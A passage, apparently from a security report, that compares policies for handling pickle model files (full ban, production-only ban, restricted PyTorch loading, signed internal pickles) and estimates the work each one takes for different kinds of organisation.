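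Full removal is the easiest policy to check once the work is finished, because any remaining pickle file is a mistake. Staff no longer need scanners, approved lists or exceptions for pickle. The policy protects researchers as well as customers, even if somebody misconfigures a container. It suits a new organisation with few old models, particularly one that mainly runs language models already published as safetensors. It can also suit an organisation where a single compromised machine could do exceptional harm, such as a weapons manufacturer. Both kinds of organisation would still have to choose serving software that doesn't load pickle from the network.

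Banning pickle only in production lets an organisation focus its conversion work on the models it intends to keep. This suits a company that tests many public models but deploys only some, provided it isolates its research machines.

With these assumptions, each production model adds about eight hours of work to the ban. Restricted loading takes the same amount of work whether or not a model reaches production, so it takes less work than the ban once more than about 52 of the 200 models are in production. Its main advantage is that it protects both research and production and leaves existing files as they are. Most models load without any change, and researchers can keep using ordinary checkpoints. It suits a laboratory that works almost entirely in PyTorch and can keep every machine on version 2.10 or later. It is a poor choice for a team with many scikit-learn models, because PyTorch's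 loader wasn't made for them.

Allowing only signed internal pickles takes the least work because nobody has to convert or rewrite anything. Models keep all their features, and a signature reveals changes to the weights, which a format ban can't do. An insurer that trains its own scikit-learn models with custom preprocessing might reasonably choose this policy if it protects both its training and production machines and refuses pickle files from outside. The policy is a poor fit for a company that regularly downloads models, because the company can't check how those files were made.

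An organisation could also combine these policies, for example by banning pickle in production, using restricted loading in research, and requiring a signature for the few pickle files that receive exceptions. This would take less work than the total for the separate policies, because a model that staff have reviewed or rewritten for the restricted loader is easier to convert later.
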